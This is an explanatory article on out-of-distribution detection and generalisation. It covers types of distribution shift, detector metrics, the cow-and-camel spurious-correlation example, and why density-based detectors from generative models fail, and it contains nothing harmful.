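# Out-of-distribution detection and out-of-distribution generalisation: what learning without labels can and cannot deliver

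## Distributions, shifts and learning without labels

A machine learning model learns a rule from examples and applies it to inputs that nobody has labelled. An image classifier, for instance, learns from photographs labelled by people and is then used on photographs that its users take. The standard theory assumes that both sets of photographs come from the same distribution. In practice, cameras and seasons change, and users upload pictures of things the developer did not anticipate. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution from the training data.

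Such an input poses two tasks. OOD detection means deciding that the input comes from outside the training distribution, and OOD generalisation means answering it correctly anyway. A system can succeed at either task and fail at the other. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier, which should reject the picture rather than force it into a food category. By contrast, the classifier should still recognise soup photographed under bad restaurant lighting.

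Much of the work on both tasks tries to do without labels, because labels are expensive while raw inputs are often cheap. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of pathology, where experts must annotate tissue slides by hand but hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides through routine work.

### Distributions and support

Take a model that looks at a small patch of lymph-node tissue and decides whether it contains tumour. Write x for the patch and y for the label, "tumour" or "normal". A joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every pairing of a patch with a label, and it factors into two parts:

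P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is the distribution of inputs, which describes how often each kind of patch turns up. The second, P(y | x), is the distribution of labels for a given patch. It puts all its weight on one label for a clear-cut patch and spreads the weight over several for a patch on which pathologists would disagree. Labelled examples are samples from the product of the two factors, while unlabelled examples are samples from P(x) alone.

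The labelled training data come from a source distribution, P_source, and the inputs the model receives in use come from a target distribution, P_target, which may differ from the source. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability (or, for continuous inputs, positive density). If the two distributions differ but have the same support, the model receives the same kinds of input in different proportions. If the target's support includes a region outside the source's, no amount of source data will contain a labelled example from that region.

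Nobody can specify the support of a distribution of photographs, so experimenters stipulate which images count as OOD. Yang and colleagues describe a common benchmark that uses CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images in ten classes) as the source and a different dataset, such as SVHN (photographs of house numbers), as OOD. The two datasets must have no classes in common.

### Four kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the labelling rule the same, so P_source(x) ≠ P_target(x) but P(y | x) is unchanged. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images with different colours and contrast, but what counts as a tumour does not change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

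Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to none of the classes in the training data. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) contrasts it with covariate shift using road scenes. Fog or snow is covariate shift, and the model should still recognise a car, whereas a bear on the road is semantic shift if the model has no class for bears. Any class the model assigned to the bear would be wrong, so the best it can do is decline to classify it.

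Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the inputs that go with each label, P(x | y), stay the same. It suits cases in which the label causes the input. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of diseases, which cause symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza cough and 20% of people without it do. In a month when 10% of patients have influenza, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. In a month when 40% have it, the probability is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. The best guess for a coughing patient changes from no influenza to influenza, even though the symptoms of influenza have not changed. Label shift therefore generally breaks the covariate shift assumption that P(y | x) stays the same, although the same chapter notes that both assumptions can hold when the input determines the label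 with certainty.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. For example, if a medical body lowers the blood pressure threshold for hypertension, clinics record the same distribution of readings, but some readings now require a different label, and the readings alone would not reveal the change.

Papers use "semantic shift" in different senses, so readers have to check the definition in each one. Yang and colleagues treat "semantic" and "label" shift as the same thing, a change in P(y) that also changes P(x). Hodge and colleagues use semantic shift as the umbrella term for label shift and concept shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "Concept/Semantic-shift" for the arrival of new classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in the labels given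 the inputs with P(x) held fixed, which most others would call concept shift. That definition is hard to reconcile with their own benchmark, which uses photographs of classes absent from training as the semantic shift, because pictures of new kinds of object surely change P(x). In work on detection, the most common sense is the one illustrated by the bear example.

Researchers also disagree about which shifts a detector should flag. Yang and colleagues report that mainstream researchers aim to detect semantic shift and expect models to cope with covariate shift, but they allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious hospital may want the model to answer only on inputs just like its training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) observes that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with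 no agreed line between them.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a numerical score. Conventions vary, but here a higher score means a less familiar input. The user picks a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score exceeds it. Two measures of detector performance dominate the literature.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random source input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs.

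FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", does need a threshold. The tester sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of source inputs as familiar, then measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. A lower share is better. The name confuses newcomers because the "positives" in this convention are the familiar inputs, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as familiar.

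Suppose twenty source images have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images have scores 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. Of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one source image and one OOD image, the OOD image has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 89, so AUROC is 0.89. Accepting 95% of the source images, or nineteen of the twenty, puts the threshold at 19. Two of the five OOD images score below 19 and are also accepted, so FPR95 is 40% despite the fairly high AUROC.

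AUROC can also fall far below 0.5, which means that the ranking is reversed. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.008 and an FPR95 of 99.9% for one simple score on text. Nearly every OOD text scored as more familiar than the source texts.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but their rarity matters a good deal in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the detector above raises about fifty false alarms per thousand inputs, because it rejects 5% of source inputs, and it catches the one OOD input with probability 0.6. Roughly one alarm in 84 is therefore genuine. This kind of arithmetic is a good reason to follow the advice of Hodge and colleagues, who tell safety engineers to specify both error rates as numbers in advance instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

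### Measuring generalisation

A generalisation test asks for answers, not scores of unfamiliarity. It measures the target risk of a model f, the average loss on labelled examples from the target distribution:

R_target(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from P_target

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Testing a method requires target labels, even when the method learned without any.

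The tissue-patch task is a standard test from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set holds 302,436 patches from thirty slides at three hospitals. One test set holds 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and a second holds 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in all three sets, so guessing scores 50%.

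Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on this task and got 85.8% accuracy at the familiar hospitals and 70.8% at the new one. When they randomly altered the training images, including their colours, accuracy at the new hospital rose to 82.0%. These baselines date from 2021 and do not show the limit of what is possible. Across repeated training runs without these alterations, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points at the familiar hospitals and 7.2 at the new one. Models trained the same way, with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals, therefore differed widely at the new one.

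An average can hide a bad failure on one group, so when the target contains several groups, Koh and colleagues typically report the worst group's result. Their classifier of land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and they judge it by the lower figure.

Research on the two tasks developed separately. The term "OOD detection" dates only from 2017, and Yang and colleagues found that existing work pursued robustness to covariate shift and awareness of semantic shift independently. Surveys have kept the same division. For example, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) explicitly excludes generalisation methods.

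### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

In its strictest sense, "unsupervised" means that there are no labels anywhere. A learner given only tissue patches can sort them into clusters or estimate how common each kind is, but nothing in the data identifies a cluster as "tumour". Unlabelled data is enough for a detection task, and *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) defines one in which the training set is a sample from P(x) alone. Zhang and colleagues also use "unsupervised" in this sense.

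Other work adds unlabelled source inputs to the labelled source data, which many authors call semi-supervised learning. In the tissue task, that would mean using the 302,436 labelled patches plus about 1.8 million unlabelled ones that Sagawa and colleagues supply from the same three hospitals. The extra patches improve the estimate of P_source(x), but none comes from the new hospital.

A third body of work, usually called unsupervised domain adaptation, combines labelled source data with unlabelled inputs from the target. For a tumour-recognition task, Sagawa and colleagues supply 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. "Unsupervised" describes only the target data, and the method still relies heavily on the source labels. Its success is therefore no evidence that a system could have learned to recognise tumours from unlabelled patches alone. In some datasets, the unlabelled data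 come from neither the source nor the target. For the wildlife-camera task, Sagawa and colleagues had no unlabelled target images and used pictures from 3,215 additional cameras instead.

In detection, "unsupervised" often means only that the detector saw no OOD examples in training. Zhang and colleagues warn of this ambiguity in a footnote. A detector built on an ordinary classifier, trained on labelled images and no OOD images, is supervised under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the source data have class labels, but semi-supervised under Hodge and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether inputs have been marked as in or out of distribution. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) uses labelled source images together with an unlabelled mixture of source and OOD images. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo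 Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "fully unsupervised" to mean without labelled examples of the shifted data, and the methods it tests under that heading include scores from a trained classifier. It is safer to list the data a method uses, as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) does when it sorts methods by whether they have labelled OOD texts, only labelled source texts, or only unlabelled source texts.

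### Representations, heads and self-supervision

A neural network classifier works in two stages. The first turns the input x into a list of numbers called the representation, or feature vector, z = φ(x). In ResNet-18, a common image network, this vector has 512 entries. Training determines what the entries represent. Inputs that the network handles alike end up with similar vectors, so the distance between vectors is a rough measure of similarity. A representation can keep or discard information, such as the colour of a stain, and both detection and generalisation depend on what it keeps.

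The second stage is the linear head, the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. For each class k, it computes a weighted sum of the features, w_k · z + b_k, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the model's answer. Labels affect the head most directly, since the weights w_k tie particular features to particular class names. Experimenters often freeze the representation and train only the head to find out how well a weighted sum of the existing features can predict the class.

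Self-supervised learning produces a representation without labels by training a network on a task whose answers come from the inputs themselves. In masked language modelling, the developer hides some of the words in a text and trains the network to fill them in. SwAV, a method for images, takes differently cropped and altered versions of one picture and trains the network to assign them to the same cluster. Developers hope that the features learned this way will also serve the task that matters, such as detecting tumours or predicting star ratings. They then use labelled data to train a head on these features, often adjusting the features as well. Whether the whole procedure counts as unsupervised, and in which sense, depends on where the inputs of the first stage came from. Sagawa and colleagues ran SwAV on unlabelled patches from the test hospital before training on the labelled source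 patches, so their procedure adapts to a known target.

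## Noticing an unfamiliar input and answering it correctly are different tasks

### A cow on the sand

A thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference between the two tasks. A developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on beaches.

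A stricter version makes the logic cleaner. Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, with 500 pictures of each. Suppose also that the software can already read off the shape of the animal and the background. That leaves four possible kinds of picture:

| Shape | Background | Training pictures | Label in training | Answer if judging by shape | Answer if judging by background |
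|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 500 | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Camel | Sand | 500 | Camel | Camel | Camel |
| Cow | Sand | 0 | – | Cow | Camel |
| Camel | Grass | 0 | – | Camel | Cow |

The counts in the third column are enough to build a detector that flags any combination with a count of zero, such as a cow on sand. The detector needs no labels, because shape and background are both part of the input, and it separates cows on sand from the training pictures perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

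The last two columns give two rules for answering. Both get all 1,000 training pictures right, so the training data give no reason to prefer either, but they disagree about the cow on sand. The count of zero does not show which rule is right. Shape seems the obvious choice to people only because they already know what "cow" means. A developer who wanted to sort pictures by terrain, and who wrote the labels as 0 and 1, could have produced exactly the same training set, and for that developer the background rule would be correct.

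Now suppose the developer collects 10,000 more pictures of cows on sand, without labels. The count rises from 0 to 10,000 and the detector stops flagging them. Both rules still fit every label in the data, and they disagree on all 10,000 new pictures. If the network judges by background, it will go on calling these cows camels, and now it will do so without a warning. (The argument has a general form, which applies whenever no assumption links the distribution of inputs to the labelling rule.)

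One labelled picture decides between the shape rule and the background rule. If a person labels a cow on sand "cow", the background rule is wrong. But four rules fit the original table, because each of its two empty rows could take either label. The new picture eliminates two of the four, leaving the shape rule and a rule that calls an animal a cow if it is cow-shaped or stands on grass. A camel on grass labelled "camel" would eliminate the second. This assumes that the labels are accurate.

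The tie between the two rules depends on every cow standing on grass. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that if grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures, the exceptions show that grass is not what "cow" means. In the example above, 100 of the 500 cows would then stand on sand, and the background rule would get all 100 wrong while the shape rule would make no mistakes. Arjovsky and colleagues propose using a second set of pictures, perhaps from another country, in which 90% of the cows stand on grass. The difference between 80% and 90% shows that the background is an unreliable guide. Both proposals depend on labelled pictures, and when the tie is exact, a developer has to break it with further information or a preference.

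Papers often cite the cow and camel classifier as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, attributes it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). That paper shows a commercial image-recognition service missing or mislabelling cows photographed on beaches, but its experiments use images from wildlife cameras. DeGrave and colleagues provide a better real example, also cited in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They found that models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on signs of where the data came from rather than on disease in the lungs.

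### Flagged or not, right or wrong

The same counting detector can run alongside a model that classifies by shape, which gets every cow on sand right, or one that classifies by background, which gets every one wrong. The detector's AUROC is 1 either way. If a coin toss replaces the detector, AUROC falls to 0.5, but the model that classifies by shape still gets every cow right. So neither ability implies the other, and real systems produce all four combinations of flagged or unflagged inputs with right or wrong answers.

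Classifiers often answer correctly on inputs that a detector flags as unfamiliar. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* tested classifiers on photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. On pictures cropped to the animal, the error rate was 8.14% at sites that appeared in training and 19.56% at new sites. A detector that flagged every picture from a new site and no others would be perfect by the usual measures, yet the classifier would be right on about four in five of the flagged pictures.

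Wang and colleagues give an example of a flagged input with a wrong answer, in which the vision system of a self-driving car, trained to recognise cars, encounters a bicycle. The flag is useful here because the system has no class for bicycles.

Usually, the detector doesn't flag an input and the model answers it correctly, as with roughly 92% of the cropped animals at familiar sites. This also happens with some shifted inputs that the detector misses. Missing a picture from a new site lowers the detector's benchmark score, but does the user no harm if the model names the right animal.

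An input is dangerous when the detector does not flag it and the classifier gets it wrong. Some of these inputs are familiar. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains examples that the classifier gets wrong. Others are unfamiliar, but the detector still does not flag them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on pictures of dogs. The training task did not require features that separate cats from dogs, so cats and dogs overlapped in the classifier's representation. A detector that measured distances in that representation reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

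*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a more worrying case in aircraft landing, where an input looks valid at the pixel level and the model produces a confident numerical output, although its representation lacks the features its last layer relies on. The proposed remedy is to monitor the representation for those features and discard the prediction if they are absent.

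### Lighting, new classes and changed answers

If the cows are still on grass but the pictures are taken at dusk, the distribution of inputs has changed, so on the literal definition a detector should flag the pictures even if the classifier still labels them correctly. Whether the flag counts as a success depends on the benchmark. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the first work to bring covariate shift into OOD detection counted every covariate-shifted input as OOD, while later benchmarks for detecting new classes counted every one as familiar. Failure detection, which aims to flag wrong answers, counts a shifted input as familiar only if the model classifies it correctly. A flag on a correctly classified cow at dusk is therefore a success under the first scheme and a false alarm under the other two.

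False alarms of this kind are probably common, since Yang and colleagues report that most earlier detectors were sensitive to covariate shift rather than semantic shift. It is also hard to predict which changes are harmless, because darkness may severely impair one model without affecting another. Wang and colleagues want a detector to flag night scenes for a car trained on daytime scenes because they expect the car to perform worse at night.

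Some covariate shifts destroy information the model needs. If ink covers a skin lesion, the lesion is still benign or malignant, but the photograph may no longer show which. Artefacts like this are not rare. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* used 25,266 clean skin photographs for training and found 8,964 with colour charts and 2,358 with ink to use as OOD tests. Hospital metadata does not record such marks, so only the image can reveal them. Ease of detection is a poor guide to an artefact's importance. One common detector had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although ink colour has nothing to do with whether the lesion is malignant.

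Better generalisation, in the sense of more accurate answers from the same list, cannot help with an unknown class. As with the bear on the road, a classifier that can answer only "cow" or "camel" has no correct answer for a goat. The developer can make declining to name an animal a correct answer by adding "neither" to the list, but the model still has to recognise when to give it. The experiment with dogs suggests that training on the known classes alone may not teach it to do so.

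The hardest case for a detector is concept shift, in which a familiar-looking input has a new right answer. In the blood pressure example, suppose the threshold falls from 140 to 130. Any detector that scores readings alone will have an AUROC of 0.5 at distinguishing readings taken before the change from those taken after it, because the two sets of scores have the same distribution. A model trained on the old labels will be wrong about every reading between 130 and 140 until the developer updates it using the announcement or new labels.

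### Which inputs a detector should flag

Yang and colleagues offer a second definition of OOD detection that deals with some of these cases. Under it, a detector should flag inputs to which the model cannot generalise or its developers do not want it to. For most image classifiers, this means flagging semantic shift, which is already the mainstream focus. But developers do not design a game-playing agent to transfer to other environments, so it should refuse to act in any environment that differs from its training environment. They apply the same strict standard to some privacy-sensitive uses.

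This is a sensible account of what users want from a detector, but it makes the detector's correct behaviour depend on the model and the developer's intentions as well as the data. For example, a detector should flag the cow on sand if the network judges by background and let it through if the network judges by shape. The table of counts is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which response is correct. Retraining the network, even on the same pictures, could also change which inputs should be flagged.

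Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should be judged by whether they discard incorrect predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. (The work on aircraft landing uses nearly the same term for a different criterion, whether an input's representation lacks the necessary features.) In experiments on popular datasets, they found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by OOD detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes a similar goal of accepting correct predictions on both familiar and covariate-shifted inputs and rejecting everything else, including all inputs from new classes.

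Errors are surely the right thing to measure when testing a monitor for safety. But a method that tries to detect them without labels needs information about the right answers, which detection seemed to avoid. If the cow and camel classifier had a perfect error detector, the developer could switch every flagged answer from "cow" to "camel" or the reverse, and the combined system would never be wrong. With two classes, recognising every error is therefore as hard as knowing every answer. With more classes, a flag rules out only one answer, but it still gives information about the right label that a table of counts does not contain.

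Flagging unfamiliar inputs can still be useful because unfamiliarity is a clue that the model may be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that neural networks tend to perform well on data from the training distribution and worse on data from outside it. The camera-trap results support this, since the error rate on cropped animals more than doubled at new sites. But they also show that unfamiliarity can be a weak clue to whether the model will get a single picture wrong.

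### What a flag is worth

A flag is useful only if it leads to action. The system can abstain or switch to a fallback, as when a self-driving car hands control to the driver. It can also ask a person for the label, which helps the model most in the long run. A flagged picture of a cow on sand is especially worth labelling, because the label shows which of the two rules is right. Yang and colleagues describe a related practice, novelty detection, in which developers collect unfamiliar inputs for the model to learn from later. Detection can therefore lead to better generalisation, but someone has to supply the labels.

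Abstaining has a price, which depends mainly on how often the model would have been right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are shifted, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. It flags 90 + 45 = 135 inputs. Suppose the model is right on 80% of shifted inputs and 92% of familiar ones, which is close to the camera-trap figures for cropped animals. If the detector is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers within each group, the results (rounded to whole inputs) are as follows:

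| Inputs | Number | Flagged | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Familiar | 900 | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 113 | 22 |

Without the detector, the model gets 92 of 1,000 inputs wrong, an error rate of 9.2%. With it, the model answers 865 of them and gets about 70 wrong, or 8.1%, a modest gain for refusing more than one input in eight. If the system refers each flagged input to a person who always answers correctly, it takes about six questions to prevent one error. Referral is therefore worthwhile only if preventing an error justifies the effort of answering roughly six questions, as it easily does for a missed tumour but probably doesn't for a mislabelled holiday photograph.

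The result is very different if the 100 shifted inputs belong to classes the model does not know. Every answer to them would be wrong, so the same 135 flags would stop about 94 errors, which is fewer than one and a half flags per error, even though the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged. Real detectors may also do better than the table shows if their scores tend to pick out the wrong answers within each group, as a score based on the model's confidence might.

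Wang and colleagues propose a measure called Outlier-Aware Accuracy, which accounts for withheld answers. It counts an accepted input as a success if the model classifies it correctly, and a flagged input as a success only if the input is OOD and the model would have misclassified it. In the first example above, the model scores 90.8% with no detector and about 81.3% with one, because the detector withholds 113 correct answers but stops only 18 errors on shifted inputs.

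For three common detection scores tested on the same kind of classifier, the ranking by average AUROC on altered images (0.726, 0.773 and 0.776) was the reverse of the ranking by Outlier-Aware Accuracy averaged over thresholds (0.661, 0.658 and 0.655). The differences in Outlier-Aware Accuracy are too small to support much of a conclusion. That measure also treats withholding a correct answer as being as bad as giving the user a wrong one, so it suits a program for sorting photographs better than one for landing aircraft.

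## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by modelling the training data

The detector in the cow and camel example could count training pictures because there were only four kinds. Real photographs rarely repeat, so counting exact matches would flag almost every new photograph. A generative model instead estimates P_source(x), the distribution of the training inputs. It learns from the inputs alone, so it is unsupervised in the strictest sense. Once trained, several kinds of generative model can compute a density for any new input.

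The argument for using that density as a detector has three premises: the model estimates P_source(x) accurately, OOD inputs are improbable under P_source(x), and improbable inputs have a low density. A user can therefore flag any input whose density falls below a threshold. Bishop proposed this in 1994. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains that the method appeals to people who want to protect a classifier because the classifier has probably seen too few examples to answer reliably where the density is low. The paper's experiments made the argument look much weaker, and researchers have since disputed all three premises.

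### House numbers that looked more familiar than the training set

Nalisnick and colleagues mainly used Glow, a normalising flow. A flow converts an image into a vector of the same length through reversible steps. It computes the image's density, p(x), from the vector's density, usually under a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and from how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. Papers usually report this density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the input (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels). Fewer bits mean a higher density.

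One copy of Glow learned from CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and another from FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The average scores were as follows:

| Training set | New images from the same set | Images from a different set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits | 2.389 bits (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 bits | 1.833 bits (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

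In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher density. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores for the SVHN house numbers was shifted towards higher densities, so the gap was not due to a few outliers. A detector that flags low densities would therefore do worse than chance.

The problem also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Glow models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) or ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) also assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. The problem persisted throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

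However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues could partly explain the gap, for a simplified version of their flow, by the variance of the two datasets. A one-dimensional example shows how this might work. Suppose the source and OOD inputs both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the source and 0.5 for the OOD inputs. Most OOD inputs then fall near 0, where the source density is highest, and the density detector has an AUROC of 0.295. If the two distributions swap roles, the AUROC rises to 0.705.

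### High density without much probability

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have very high density but almost no probability if its volume is small enough. This is common in high dimensions.

A Gaussian distribution over 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at the centre, where every value is 0. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, in a thin shell around a radius of √3072, or 55.4. The density at the centre is e^1536 (about 10^667) times the density in the shell, yet samples almost never fall near the centre. In the units of the table above, this is a difference in log-density of 0.72 bits per dimension, which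 is of the same order as the gaps in the experiments.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that real generative models behave in much the same way. If a Gaussian over images is centred on an all-grey image, that image has the highest density, but no sample looks grey. Their earlier model of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet they never saw it generate one. The model trained on CIFAR-10 also never generated anything that looked like a house number. On this account, the third premise is false, because an input can have a high density and still be improbable, meaning that the model would practically never produce anything like it.

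### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection, which applies even in one dimension. Suppose a detector sees only the brightness of a picture, a number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that dark pictures are rarer than bright ones. The developer could just as well store x² or x⁴, since anyone can recover x from either. If z = f(x) is the stored value, its density is the old density divided by the rate at which f stretches the scale:

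p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

This gives very different verdicts on the same two pictures:

| Stored value | Density at brightness 0.1 | Density at brightness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A density detector flags the dark picture if the file stores x and the bright picture if it stores x⁴. If the file stores x², both pictures have the same density. The same principle applies to images, where a Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume, replaces the derivative. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, every continuous distribution has an invertible map that makes it uniform. Every input then has the same density, so a test based on typical densities also fails.

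The argument rests on the principle that a good detector should give the same answer in any coordinates, at least with unlimited data and a perfect model, because whether an object is strange does not depend on the file format. A perfect classifier has this property. The principle seems right to me as a requirement on an ideal method, but that idealisation limits how far the argument applies in practice. The proof also assumes that the source distribution has positive density everywhere, so it does not cover inputs with zero density, which have zero density in every coordinate system. With discrete data, changing the coding does not change the probability of any image. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still fails on images of house numbers, so coordinates cannot be the whole explanation for such failures.

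### The half of the ratio that is missing

What a user wants to know is how likely it is that a given input is OOD. If a share π of inputs comes from an OOD distribution with density q(x), and the rest come from the source with density p(x), Bayes' rule gives:

P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

This probability rises with the ratio q(x)/p(x), and ranking inputs by that ratio gives the best possible detector. The ratio is the same in any coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But a generative model of the training data supplies only p(x), and the developer usually doesn't know q(x).

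Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a source distribution N(0, 1), which has mean 0 and variance 1, and an OOD distribution N(2, 1). The ratio of the OOD density to the source density is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector gives larger numbers a higher OOD score. The source density depends only on the distance from 0, so a detector that uses it gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though −2 is almost certainly a source input.

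This mistake lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.855. Let x be a random source input and y a random OOD input. The difference y − x is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability 0.921, which is the AUROC of the ratio. The density detector ranks the pair correctly if |y| > |x|, which happens when y − x and y + x have the same sign. The difference and the sum are independent and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the density detector's AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

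A wrong model of the source can do better than the true one. If the model places the centre at −1 instead of 0, AUROC rises to 0.919, and it approaches 0.921 as the centre moves towards minus infinity, where the model describes the training data infinitely badly. This only works because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right, as the last column shows:

| Detector | AUROC if OOD is N(2, 1) | AUROC if OOD is N(−2, 1) |
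|---|---|---|
| True source density | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Density of a model centred at −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Ratio calculated for N(2, 1) | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The true density p(x) is a cautious choice, and the ratio between p(x) and the OOD density q(x) is an excellent choice if the developer knows which OOD inputs to expect. Li and colleagues write that knowing p(x) generally gives no information about the ratio, which is a little too strong. If q(x) is constant, ranking inputs by low density and ranking them by the ratio give the same order. Using a density detector therefore amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space in whichever coordinates the developer chose, which is a poor assumption for images of house numbers.

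Their 2025 experiments showed the same tension in larger models. They modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with a Gaussian mixture, using one cluster for each class, and then worsened the fit by gradually replacing the fitted covariance with a trivial one. The mixture fitted the source data less well, but detection of photographs from new classes improved at every step. (The mixture uses class labels, so it is not strictly unsupervised.) They also trained normalising flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst fit were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit went with a lower AUROC.

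### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the original idea of detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low density, and attribute its failures to errors in the models' density estimates. They expect no house numbers among samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even infinitely many. If house numbers lie outside its support, their true density is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them. On this view, the first premise is the false one, because the models assign density where there should be none.

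Zhang and colleagues use a small calculation to show how a model could give house numbers such a high density yet rarely generate them. Suppose there are a million possible source images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible OOD images. A model moves 1% of the probability from the source images to the OOD images. Each OOD image now has probability 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, which is slightly more than each source image has, yet 99% of the images the model generates are still source images. Its average log-likelihood on source images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more likely than any source image, and the average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.0001. House numbers might well be a small group like this, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

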